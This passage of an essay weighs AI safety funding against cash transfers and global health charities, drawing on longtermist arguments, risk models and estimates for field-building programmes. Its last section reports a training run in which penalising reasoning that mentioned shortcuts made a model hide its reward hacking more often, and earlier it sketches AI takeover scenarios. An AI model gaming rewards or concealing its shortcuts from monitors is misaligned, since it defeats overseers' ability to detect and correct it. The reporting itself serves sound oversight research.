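Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a poorer person's dollars. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, a paper published by the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that many US federal agencies could do so. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar matters about 71 times as much to someone on $785 a year as to an American who consumes $56,000. Multiplying $140,000 by 71 gives about $10 million, so the two lives count equally again. These weights would bring Jones's approach much closer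 to GiveWell's, but the result would no longer be what people are willing to pay.

### Whether a government should spend at all

The unweighted figure is still useful to a government, because it rarely has to choose between AI safety and cash for households in Malawi. It has to decide whether a programme is worth more to its citizens than the taxes that pay for it, and it already decides this way on road safety. At $10 million per life, the US government should accept any project that cuts the risk of extinction by one basis point for less than $340 billion, even if it cares only about Americans alive today.

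Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, see cost-benefit analysis as a better guide for democracies than arguments about future generations, because it limits spending to what the protection is worth to people alive now, while those arguments could require extreme sacrifices from them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and also find that even a low risk justifies large payments to reduce it. Jones assumes that AI will be built, but the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model can decline to build it, and may prefer to if no amount of spending can remove the risk of extinction.

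Governments may not behave as these models recommend. Chevalier examined US spending on asteroid defence, which also protects against a small chance of enormous loss. On a generous estimate, the US spent $3 billion, and Chevalier guesses that this lowered the ten-year risk of a strike devastating the country by 12 in a million. That is about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the value in Jones's model. Perhaps people find very small probabilities hard to judge, or don't see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths.

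This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the $750,000 is again a price, and the government might have been willing to pay more. NASA may have paid so little because one successful mission achieved a great deal. Chevalier has to assume that NASA could have kept buying protection at the same rate in order to treat the figure as the most the government would pay.

Even valuing lives in dollars is less settled than it was. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, because it considers the estimates too uncertain. The agency says it still considers the health effects, but law professor Richard Revesz argues that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs to industry still have one. Estimates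 of AI risk are much more uncertain than estimates of the harm from these pollutants.

Chevalier also notes that one country's spending on AI risk protects everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. A country of 4 million people that valued each life at $5 million would value a one-basis-point reduction in risk at $2 billion. It would turn down a $3 billion project that achieved this reduction, even though the project would avert 800,000 expected deaths worldwide. If 100 such countries split the cost equally, each would pay $30 million for the same $2 billion benefit.

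## Where a shared measure of welfare is missing

### A universal cash bar and what replaced it

In 2015, Open Philanthropy, a large funder that was then still part of GiveWell, wrote that any grant should by default look significantly better than giving the same sum in cash to extremely poor people. Staff were to compare by intuition where they could not calculate this. Within about two years, Open Philanthropy limited this standard to grants meant to help people alive now, because of considerations about animals and future generations.

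The difficulty is clearest when comparing help for people with help for animals. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) compared GiveWell's top charity, which prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns to free hens from cages, which did the equivalent of adding a year to a hen's life for about one cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters one-hundredth as much, they did 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, they did none. No trial of the campaigns could narrow this range, because it depends on how much someone values a hen's year relative to a person's.

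If a funder gives each moral view a probability and takes the average, the result depends on the unit of value, as Open Philanthropy pointed out in a January 2018 post about animals. The same is true for future generations. Suppose a funder is evenly split between counting only the 8 billion people alive today and also counting 100 trillion future people. If the unit is one life saved today, preventing extinction is worth either 8 billion or about 100 trillion units, which averages to about 50 trillion. If the unit is instead the prevention of extinction, a life saved today is worth either one 8-billionth or about one 100-trillionth of a unit, which averages to about one 16-billionth. Preventing extinction is therefore worth about 50 trillion lives with the first unit and about 16 billion with the second, although the funder's beliefs haven't changed.

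Multiples of cash are measured in a unit based on people alive now, so averaging them gives the 50 trillion. Open Philanthropy found the equivalent choice more intuitive for animals but knew of no clear principle to justify it.

It adopted worldview diversification instead. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about morality and evidence that favours a certain kind of giving. The funder sets a budget for each worldview it finds plausible. The 2018 post proposed giving at least half the money to improving the long-term future and about a tenth to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Each budget would have its own standard for grants, so there would no longer be a single benchmark. A year later, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the post still described the organisation's views on the main difficulties.

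The current policy, described in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, has four worldviews, which focus on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient Giving rejects a "common currency", such as the value of saving a human life today, because it thinks the worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters. It admits that this position is controversial in philosophy, and that dividing money among the worldviews will not do the most good by any single standard.

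Diminishing returns also give a practical reason for separate budgets. Karnofsky guessed that, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money in one field achieves only about twice as much good. Cash transfers are an exception because their returns barely diminish. Suppose there are ten fields, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Equal sums in all ten produce 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best one produces 5 × 2 = 10. But if the best field were 10,000 times as good as the others, putting everything into it would produce 20,000 units, compared with 10,009 from equal sums. The practical case therefore holds only if the fields are roughly comparable in value, and people disagree about whether they are.

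A funder that keeps separate budgets also has to decide how large each one should be. If it moves $100 million from bednets to AI safety, it is acting as though the money does more good there, whether or not it calculates a multiple. Chappell, in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* (2024), likes the policy of separate budgets but argues that the usual list of worldviews justifies it poorly. In particular, the list doesn't explain why a funder should give so much to global health charities when work on animals and the long-term future competes for the same money.

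### Who counts

A donor who counts only people alive today can convert reductions in AI risk into an equivalent amount of cash transfers without a theory about future generations. For other donors, the result depends on how many people will live if humanity survives, how good their lives will be, and whether it matters that they exist.

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future should decide how society spends its money. They write that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety, so they use guesses that they consider very cautious. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% and assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, at a cost of $10 billion per basis point.

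At that price, AI safety spending is expected to save fewer lives per dollar than bednets if only existing people count. Each $100 averts 0.008 expected deaths, compared with 0.025 for bednets at the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill use. In GiveWell's terms, AI safety spending is about 2.4 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, well below the 6x bar.

Greaves and MacAskill then include future people in the calculation. Their smallest estimate is 100 trillion lives, or 10 billion a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. On that estimate, $100 of AI safety work is as valuable as saving 100 lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ lives, because even a small chance that humanity settles other star systems, or that conscious digital minds exist, raises the average enormously. This makes the same $100 as valuable as saving a trillion lives.

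The philosopher David Thorstad disputes numbers like these in *High risk, low reward* without disputing that future people count. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each one. Surviving the present century is then worth *v* ÷ *r*, counting this century and all those that might follow. If a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, the chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. Its value is therefore:

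*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The size of the risk doesn't affect the project's value, because a greater risk gives the project more to prevent but also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life. If the risk is 20% a century, the whole expected future is worth four centuries.

Thorstad finds that the value of reducing risk can be far larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably not reach the safe period anyway.

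The table applies these beliefs to the same AI safety work, at $10 billion per basis point. Each future life counts for 90 units, the same as averting an average death today, and the rows based on Thorstad's models use a figure of 10 billion lives a century.

| Belief about the future | Lives at stake | Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8 billion | 2.4x |
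| Extinction risk stays at 20% a century | 50 billion | 15x |
| Risk is 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | about 200 billion | about 60x |
| Risk is 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 8 trillion | 2,400x |
| Humanity lasts a million years on Earth | 100 trillion | 30,000x |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 300 trillion x |
| 100 trillion future lives, each slightly bad | 100 trillion | about −300x |

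The last row assumes that an average future life is slightly bad, with a negative value 1% as large as the value of a good life. Preventing extinction would still save 8 billion people, but there would be so many future lives that even this small harm per life would outweigh that benefit.

How much weight someone gives to later years also matters. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument would fail if people discounted future welfare even modestly just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the 100 trillion lives shrink to the equivalent of about 10 billion. They respond that almost all moral philosophers, and many economists, reject such discounting.

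Thorstad's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns a forecast. Anyone who believes the risk is high now and the future is vast has to explain why the risk will soon fall and stay low for thousands of centuries. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser or more united. Thorstad replies that a world government would answer to at most about twenty times as many people as the largest countries do today, which would not give it enough extra reason to reduce the risk. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but new technology may create dangers faster than that spending removes them.

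These replies leave out the most relevant possibility here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one system that can manage the other risks. Thorstad mentions this argument but does not address it. A donor who accepts the argument can reasonably use one of the larger numbers, though the multiple will then depend on what AI does after the catastrophe is avoided.

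A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains more generally that Thorstad and other academic critics pay too little attention to the chance that their models are wrong. If a donor is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century, and gives a 1% chance to the future of 100 trillion lives, the expected number of lives at stake rises from 50 billion to about 1 trillion, and the multiple from 15x to about 315x. The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the result comes from a scenario the donor considers very unlikely.

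Another disagreement comes from population ethics, which studies the value of creating people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is therefore bad for the people it kills, but people who never come to exist lose nothing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some AI catastrophes would leave a large population alive under bad conditions. Preventing one would improve lives that would exist anyway, which most person-affecting views count as a benefit. It would also be worthwhile to someone who expects the future to be bad on average. This is a good reply, but it depends on outcomes other than extinction, which have no value on GiveWell's scale.

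### Whose choice it is

If recipients can't buy something, their spending doesn't show whether they value it. If a funder divided $1 billion equally among 8 billion people, each would get 12.5 cents, and nobody could use it to buy a share of safety from AI.

Suppose that $1 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one basis point. On the lower estimate of the value of a statistical life for someone living on $785 a year, that person might value the reduction at about $14. If all 8 billion people valued it at only $14, it would be worth $112 billion in total. But a person who put their own 12.5 cents towards AI safety would lower the risk by only about one in 80 trillion, which is worth about two billionths of a dollar to them, so it would make sense for them to spend the money on something else. The fact that poor households don't buy AI safety is therefore not evidence about whether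 they want it.

An evaluator can still express the value of safety in units of cash, as evaluators do for disease control. A funder could learn what people want by asking them what they would give up for a lower risk, or by letting them vote on it.

The result of a vote would depend on who was asked. On GiveWell's figures, $1 billion given through GiveDirectly would reach about 770,000 households in Rwanda, with $1,100 each. If a household of 4.3 people valued the basis point at $14 per person, it would be worth about $60 to them, and they would choose the cash. Almost everyone else in the world would choose the safety spending, because the cash would give them nothing. Future people, who might have the most at stake, can't vote. The Rwandan trials compared a programme and cash as two ways of helping the same people. Here the funder is choosing which people to help, and asking recipients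 or non-recipients what they prefer can't settle that.

Some funders do not claim to follow majority preferences. Interviewed in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger described AI safety expertise as a public good that philanthropy can pay for before governments are ready to regulate. He also thought philanthropy was well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority behind them. This is a reasonable defence of funding unpopular work, but funders who rely on it lose the main attraction of cash, which is that they don't have to decide what is good for other people.

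### A near-certain gain or a tiny chance of a vast one

If $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), a $1 million grant has a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction. The grant would avert 800 deaths on average, counting only people alive today. The same money spent on bednets, at $5,000 per life, would avert about 200 deaths and very probably save many people. Someone who cares only about the average should choose AI safety, but many people would still choose the bednets.

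Karnofsky defends judging grants by their average outcome, because a funder has less reason than an investor to avoid risk. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, which is much worse than missing a gain, while a funder whose grant fails has only done no good with that grant. Coefficient Giving still makes this argument, although it also says that the uncertainty between worldviews is deeper than the uncertainty an investor faces.

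Risk aversion may not favour bednets. Greaves and MacAskill point out that someone who is more worried about the worst outcomes should pay more to prevent a catastrophe, as a homeowner pays for fire insurance despite expecting to lose money on it. The preference for bednets comes from wanting to be confident that one's own money made a difference, which is a different kind of caution. A donor might well want that confidence, but the people at risk have no reason to care whose grant protected them.

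Another way to avoid chasing tiny probabilities is to ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. But the answer then depends on how the donor groups the grants. One grant with a one in 10 million chance of success would count for nothing, while 1,000 such grants would together have a one in 10,000 chance and count in full. The same problem would arise with voting or carbon emissions, where each person's contribution is tiny. It seems better to judge the whole programme and then ask whether a further grant adds its share.

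A stronger reason for caution is that nobody can tell a chance of one in 10 million from one in 10 billion. At the lower figure, the AI safety grant averts less than one death on average. Berger described the reasoning behind the early AI grants as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That phrase can refer to the chance of a catastrophe or to the chance that a grant prevents one. Forecasters have estimated the chance of a catastrophe, and even the cautious ones do not think it is as low as one in 10 million. The chance that a particular grant prevents a catastrophe is much smaller, and there is much less evidence about it.

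### Outcomes other than death

GiveWell's scale has weights for deaths, disability and consumption. Greaves and MacAskill describe two kinds of AI catastrophe that might change these very little. In one, AI systems take control from humanity and keep it. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses advanced AI to dominate the world, with an AI police force to stop rebellions and an AI army to stop coups, and then passes power to an AI successor with the same goals. Both could last as long as civilisation does, and neither has to reduce the population.

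An evaluator could measure the harm of a permanent dictatorship the way GiveWell measures the harm of disability. Suppose life under it would be 10% worse for everyone alive today, and each person has 40 years left. At GiveWell's weight of 2.3 units for a healthy year, each person would lose about nine units, a tenth of the weight of a death. Lowering the chance of the dictatorship by one basis point would then be worth about a tenth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by the same amount. If life were 50% worse, lowering the chance of the dictatorship would be worth about half as much as lowering the chance of extinction.

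There is no agreed basis for choosing between the 10% and the 50%. Coefficient Giving says that how to trade off income, length of life and expanded rights has no clear answer. Researchers could survey people who have lived under dictatorships and in democracies, much as IDinsight asked people in Ghana and Kenya to weigh lives against income. But about a quarter of IDinsight's respondents in Kenya would not trade a child's life for any amount of cash, and some people may also refuse to trade political freedom for cash.

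A future controlled by AI is even harder to value. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that its population might consist almost entirely of digital minds, which could have a moral status comparable to ours. Someone who counts the welfare of those minds might see losing control as much less bad than extinction if the minds were conscious and happy, but much worse if they were conscious and suffering. The effects of cash transfers on poor households provide no evidence about whether a computer program has experiences.

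People who focus on the long-term future sometimes use a different measure. In a 2018 post, Open Philanthropy proposed judging long-term grants by how much they improve the odds that civilisation reaches a highly "enlightened, empowered, and robust state". This measure suits AI safety better than a count of deaths because it covers extinction, dictatorship and loss of control. But two grantmakers could easily disagree about what an enlightened state is, and nobody knows how many doublings of a poor person's consumption such a state is worth.

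### The cross-cause model

Kaleem (2024), in *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions*, asked an online forum how much more cost-effective the best long-term work was than giving to GiveDirectly. One respondent said an answer was largely impossible by definition, because nobody can wait 1,000 years to check the results. Another listed estimates for other causes in multiples of GiveWell's top charities. One of these estimates put lobbying to limit nuclear arsenals at 5,000 times as cost-effective as those charities, but the person who cited it guessed the true figure was more like ten. None of the respondents gave a number for AI safety.

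A third reply recommended Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, which remains the fullest attempt to compare causes despite these differences. The original version estimated the years of healthy life that projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk would save per $1,000. A donor who gave chickens no moral weight could get a different ranking from one who gave them substantial weight. The newer version, which guides Rethink Priorities' fund, combines several worldviews instead of requiring each donor to choose one.

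Even the entry for cash was uncertain. The original calculator's default estimate was that cash transfers save about two years of healthy life per $1,000, while a user working from GiveWell's estimates got 1.2 years. Rethink Priorities replied that its global health figures were accurate only to about a factor of ten, and that it had not tried to settle the disagreements between GiveWell and Open Philanthropy about what different benefits are worth. An error in the value of cash changes every estimate expressed as a multiple of cash by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change how AI safety compares with animal welfare.

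Some of the newer model's worldviews give less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile, which can matter much more. A grant with a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction achieves nothing in almost every outcome, so all of its benefit lies above that threshold. Applying the discount to final outcomes could remove most of the grant's value, while applying it to uncertainty about the grant's average effect would affect only the most optimistic estimates. Two donors who both discount extreme results could therefore still disagree about whether AI safety is worth funding.

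The results also depend on how the worldviews are combined. Suppose a donor is evenly split between counting only existing people and also counting 100 trillion future lives, and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's price of $10 billion per basis point. AI safety rates 2.4x on the first view and 30,000x on the second, while GiveWell's programmes rate at least 6x. These figures leave out any effect of bednets on later generations. Averaging the two views gives AI safety about 15,000x, so it receives all the money. If each view instead controls half the money, half goes to AI safety and half to GiveWell. The donor's beliefs and the evidence are the same in both cases, and the model can't show which method is right.

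Using the model can still show donors that they are wrong about their own reasons. Someone who thinks they prefer bednets because the evidence for AI safety is weak may find that AI safety ranks higher even when they enter a very low chance of success. Their real objection may be to counting future people, or to relying on small probabilities.

### When the disputes cancel out

Most of these disagreements matter less to someone who has already decided to fund AI safety. Suppose two projects each cost $1 billion, and one lowers the risk of extinction this decade by two basis points while the other lowers it by one. A donor who counts only existing people would rate them at 48 and 24 times the value of cash transfers. A donor who expects 100 trillion future lives would rate them at 600,000 and 300,000 times. Both would find the first project twice as good as the second.

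The value of the future, GiveWell's weight for a death and the value of a dollar of cash are the same for both projects, so they cancel out when the donor divides one project's estimate by the other's. The public-good problem also disappears, because both projects protect the same people. A donor who expects the future to be bad enough would fund neither project, but would still agree about which one lowers the risk more.

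Ranking projects by how much they reduce risk works only if they change the chance of the same outcome at about the same time, because timing can reverse the ranking. Suppose one project prevents a basis point of extinction risk five years from now, and another prevents two basis points 35 years from now. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, the earlier project gives each of them a one in 10,000 chance of gaining 35 years. The later project gives them twice the chance of gaining only five years. A donor who counts only existing people would rate the earlier project 3.5 times as highly, while a donor who cares mainly about the long-term future would rate the later project about twice as highly.

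A lasting effect can also reverse the ranking. Thorstad gives a formula for the value of a project that lowers the risk in every century, such as founding an institution that never stops working. The value is *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × *v* ÷ *r*, where *f* is the fraction by which the project cuts the risk, *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century. A project that cuts only this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1 of a century, whatever the risk. If the risk is 20% a century, a project that cuts the risk by 1% in every century is worth only about 0.05 of a century, because humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much. If the risk is 1% a century, the permanent project is worth about one century, ten times as much as the other. A technical fix for today's AI systems and a treaty meant to last for generations might differ in this way, though hardly any treaty could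 last as long as the formula assumes.

Projects that prevent different kinds of catastrophe are the hardest to rank. Suppose one project lowers the risk of extinction by one basis point, and another lowers the risk of a permanent dictatorship, under which life would be 10% worse, by five. For a donor who counts only existing people, the extinction project is twice as good, since it averts 800,000 expected deaths and the other prevents harm equivalent to 400,000. A donor who counts 100 trillion future lives in full would agree, because the dictatorship would still do only a tenth of the harm of extinction. A third donor might care how well future people live but see no loss if they never exist. For that donor, the extinction project still averts only 800,000 deaths, while the dictatorship project prevents harm equivalent to 5 billion, so the dictatorship project is more than 6,000 times as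 good.

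## Whether the results of AI safety work can be measured

Two donors who agree about the value of a life and the importance of future people can still disagree about whether a grant achieved anything. When GiveDirectly sends money to a household, researchers can visit a year later and compare that household with one that received nothing. If a fellowship trains 40 AI safety researchers and no catastrophe follows, that is weak evidence that the fellowship helped, because most people would have expected no catastrophe without it.

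NunoSempere considered ten ways for a funder to decide whether a project that aims to reduce existential risk is worth its cost, and recommended only two without reservation.

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No | Nobody can rerun the world with and without a project |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No | They need a separate world for each combination of contributors |
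| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No | Most projects offer too few cases to compare |
| Direct estimates of risk reduced | With effort | Maybe | They make projects comparable, but few people will believe the inputs |
| Relative value comparisons | Yes | Maybe | They capture people's intuitions, but are slow and opaque |
| Intermediate measures | Yes | Yes | Evaluators can count them, and they may track the final goal |
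| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes | A funder only needs to know enough to decide |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really | Other funders have their own constraints and beliefs |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation | Funders can't yet do without it, but it depends on good judgement |
| Scoring rubrics | Yes | No | Twice the score doesn't mean twice the value |

Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing credit. Suppose a law passes only if two campaign groups both lobby for it. If each group's effect were measured in a separate trial, each would get credit for the whole law, and the results would add up to two laws. The Shapley method averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined, which gives each of them half the credit. NunoSempere suggests a rough version for everyday use, reducing a project's estimated effect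 in proportion to the number of other people or steps its success depends on.

Relying on other funders' judgment takes less work. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which NunoSempere first wanted to use as a reference point, tends to spend about an hour on each grant. And if several funders each wait for another to approve a project, the project may get no funding.

A funder can use sanity checks to see whether an organisation is doing anything at all, whether its costs are absurd, and whether some other available project is plainly better. These checks are good for rejecting projects but can't rank the ones that pass. To rank those, the funder can use intermediate measures, which count things on the way to the final goal, such as researchers trained or papers written.

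### What a funder could randomise

A fellowship with more good applicants than places could hold a lottery among the borderline ones, much as the Rwandan training trial did. NunoSempere also suggests comparing the applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be almost equally promising. Either method would improve on the figures fellowships publish now. For example, the 75% of earlier MATS alumni who work in the field probably include some who would have done so anyway.

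A fellowship cohort has too few applicants near the cut-off to measure the fellowship's effect precisely. If 75% of 40 fellows just above the cut-off went on to work in AI safety, compared with 55% of 40 applicants just below it, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-percentage-point difference would run from about zero to 40 points. Ten such cohorts would narrow the interval to between 14 and 26 points. At two cohorts a year, that would take five years, and the fellowship would probably have changed by then.

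The comparison also shows only how the fellowship affects borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from it than the best ones. Some rejected applicants will join a different fellowship, which makes the effect look smaller. Even so, this is the best evidence anyone could realistically collect about a fellowship, and an organisation that already keeps its applicants' scores could collect it cheaply.

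Campaigns for new laws are harder to test. Researchers could in principle compare lobbying across many times and places, but a group seeking a particular law from a particular legislature has only one case to study.

None of these designs would show whether the extra researchers or laws made a catastrophe less likely. A forum user replying to Kaleem quoted the Long-Term Future Fund's website, where the fund concedes that there is no robust way to know whether success on such measures improves the long-term future.

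### Counting research years

The most elaborate intermediate measure dates from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in the field, commissioned models of its own and other groups' training programmes. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist's topic has to be as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with inputs designed for that purpose. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula:

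research years per participant = role × ability × total over the career of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The evaluator calculates this with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do have 58-year careers, and the programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each participant adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so ten add 11.6, or 58 research years per $1 million.

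The full models give very different results for real programmes. The table shows how many research years $1 million buys before and after the models discount those years for coming later, for lower productivity and for the chance that people leave the field.

| Programme | Cost | Before marking down | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 340 | 4.7 |
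| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| One scientist funded for a year | $500,000 | – | 170 |
| One PhD student funded for five years | $250,000 | – | 35 |

It is to the Center's credit that its own summer course, which it had since replaced, did badly.

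The models forecast careers that had mostly not happened, so they measure results only loosely. The modellers describe most of their assumptions as second-hand guesses, made after a moment's thought and then adjusted for consistency. They had not discussed the inputs for the Atlas Fellowship with its main organisers, and they left out any benefit it had beyond technical safety research.

The largest judgements are in the quality adjustments. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Spending $500,000 to fund one scientist for a year produces 84 "research years", because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and that the topic, trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI system), is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the topic were only twice as relevant, the same money would buy about 17 research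 years.

The models also discount research by 20% for each year it lies in the future, on the assumption that people who join a new field early do the most to shape it. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now counts for 0.17 of a year today. If safety research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because researchers had more advanced AI to study, the same year would count for 4.3 years. The choice of discount rate barely changes the ranking of most of the programmes, but the student group comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

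*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the method to a prize, a workshop and a social event at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The Center modeled the social, which cost $5,200, as producing 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. That is about 1,500 times the figure for the summer course. An event this cheap will look highly cost-effective on almost any assumption that it changes what a few guests work on. A survey of the guests should test that assumption before anyone funds many more socials.

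### Counting minutes of attention

In 2025, the crowdfunding platform Manifund published a comparison of people who make videos about AI safety. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, presented it as a first step towards a "GiveWell for AI safety" and started with videos because their audiences are easy to count. The formula is:

quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

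"Audience" is 1 for a random person and usually between 1 and 10 for the viewers of these channels. "Fidelity" covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known AI safety YouTuber. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

Suppose a ten-minute video costs $3,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. That comes to about 330,000 minutes of viewing. Multiplying by scores of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment gives 495,000 adjusted minutes, or 165 per dollar.

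Abramovitch collected view counts with a script, asked creators for their own data, and assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video where no better figure was available. Costs included the creators' unpaid time, minus their advertising income. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A dollar would buy ten minutes of viewing from someone paid the world's average income, about eight minutes through YouTube advertising, or about eight through a Super Bowl advert (24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience). The paid-viewer and YouTube advertising figures are not adjusted for quality, so part of the gap comes from the quality weights.

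The creator of one channel, The Inside View, quickly found errors. Correcting the viewing figures and using a lower cost raised the estimate for its short videos from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, which included earlier unpaid work, and using that cost gave a corrected figure of 160. The published figure was too low by a factor of about ten or twenty, depending on the cost used.

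The two also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch gave the channel's longer videos a combined score of 0.2, and the creator gave them 2.7. Viewing data can't settle such a difference. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and rated Miles's audience very highly after nearly all of them named Miles first. Most of the 50 were at social events or a shared venue in San Francisco, so the score partly reflects what people close to AI safety already like. Abramovitch also suggests that an audience of only the US president might score a billion. At that score, five minutes of the president's time would be worth as much as $25 million spent on a channel that delivers 200 adjusted minutes per dollar.

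People repeated the numbers more readily than the caveats. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship*, a pitch for a three-month programme for 20 new video makers, promises about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. Abramovitch had warned that the comparison measured average results, whereas a funder needs to know what an additional dollar would do. The fellowship's money would go to people who are just starting, and most new channels never find a large audience.

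### The exchange rate between research and videos

Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on either undergraduate research stipends, which would produce 340 research years, or a video channel, which would produce 200 million adjusted minutes of viewing. Even if both figures are accurate, the donor can't choose between the projects without a way to compare research years with minutes. The projects are equally good only if one research year is worth about 590,000 adjusted minutes.

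One way to convert viewing time into research years is to estimate how many viewers become safety researchers. The 200 million minutes are about 3.3 million hours. If one viewer becomes a safety researcher for every 100,000 hours watched, and each does ten quality-adjusted years of work, the channel produces about 330 research years, roughly as many as the stipends. If it takes a million hours, the channel produces 33, about a tenth as many as the stipends. Neither estimate counts viewers who vote differently or write to a politician, and influencing them may be the main reason to make the videos.

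In a discussion of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, one contributor assumed that each new researcher does ten years of research. At a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, that gives 333 research years per $1 million. If AI changes the field so fast that each person does only two useful years, the figure falls to 67.

In a reply to Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, tried to measure the effects of a law and a year of research in the same unit. He gave a campaign to regulate the training of advanced AI a 4% chance of passing a law, and guessed that the law would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The campaign's expected effect is then 0.04 × 0.01, or 400 microdooms (one-in-a-million reductions in risk).

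To value research, Larsen assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the technical alignment problem, and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs to survive. An average year of research is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms, which makes the campaign worth about 240 research years.

Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and thought ten hours' work on each could narrow them a great deal. That seems optimistic. Ten hours would improve the 4% estimate, because there are records of how often bills pass, but it is hard to see what anyone could look up to improve the estimate of 1% of the problem solved. Another commenter wasn't sure what it meant for alignment to be "50% of what is necessary", since the effect of solving it would depend on how much other progress people had made.

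### When the measure improves and the aim is missed

Funders who pay for an intermediate measure will tend to get more of it, but this helps only if the measure still reflects progress toward the goal. Viewing time, for example, can rise because a channel buys promotion. The creator of The Inside View pointed to signs of paid promotion in some podcasts, such as 20,000 views with only 50 likes.

A case from AI training is more worrying. A model in training sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Developers can often catch this by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

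Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to mention shortcuts less often.

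Anyone who counted only the mentions would have reported a great success. Google found the problem because it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning and compared the run with another. A donor reading a grantee's annual report usually can't make either check.

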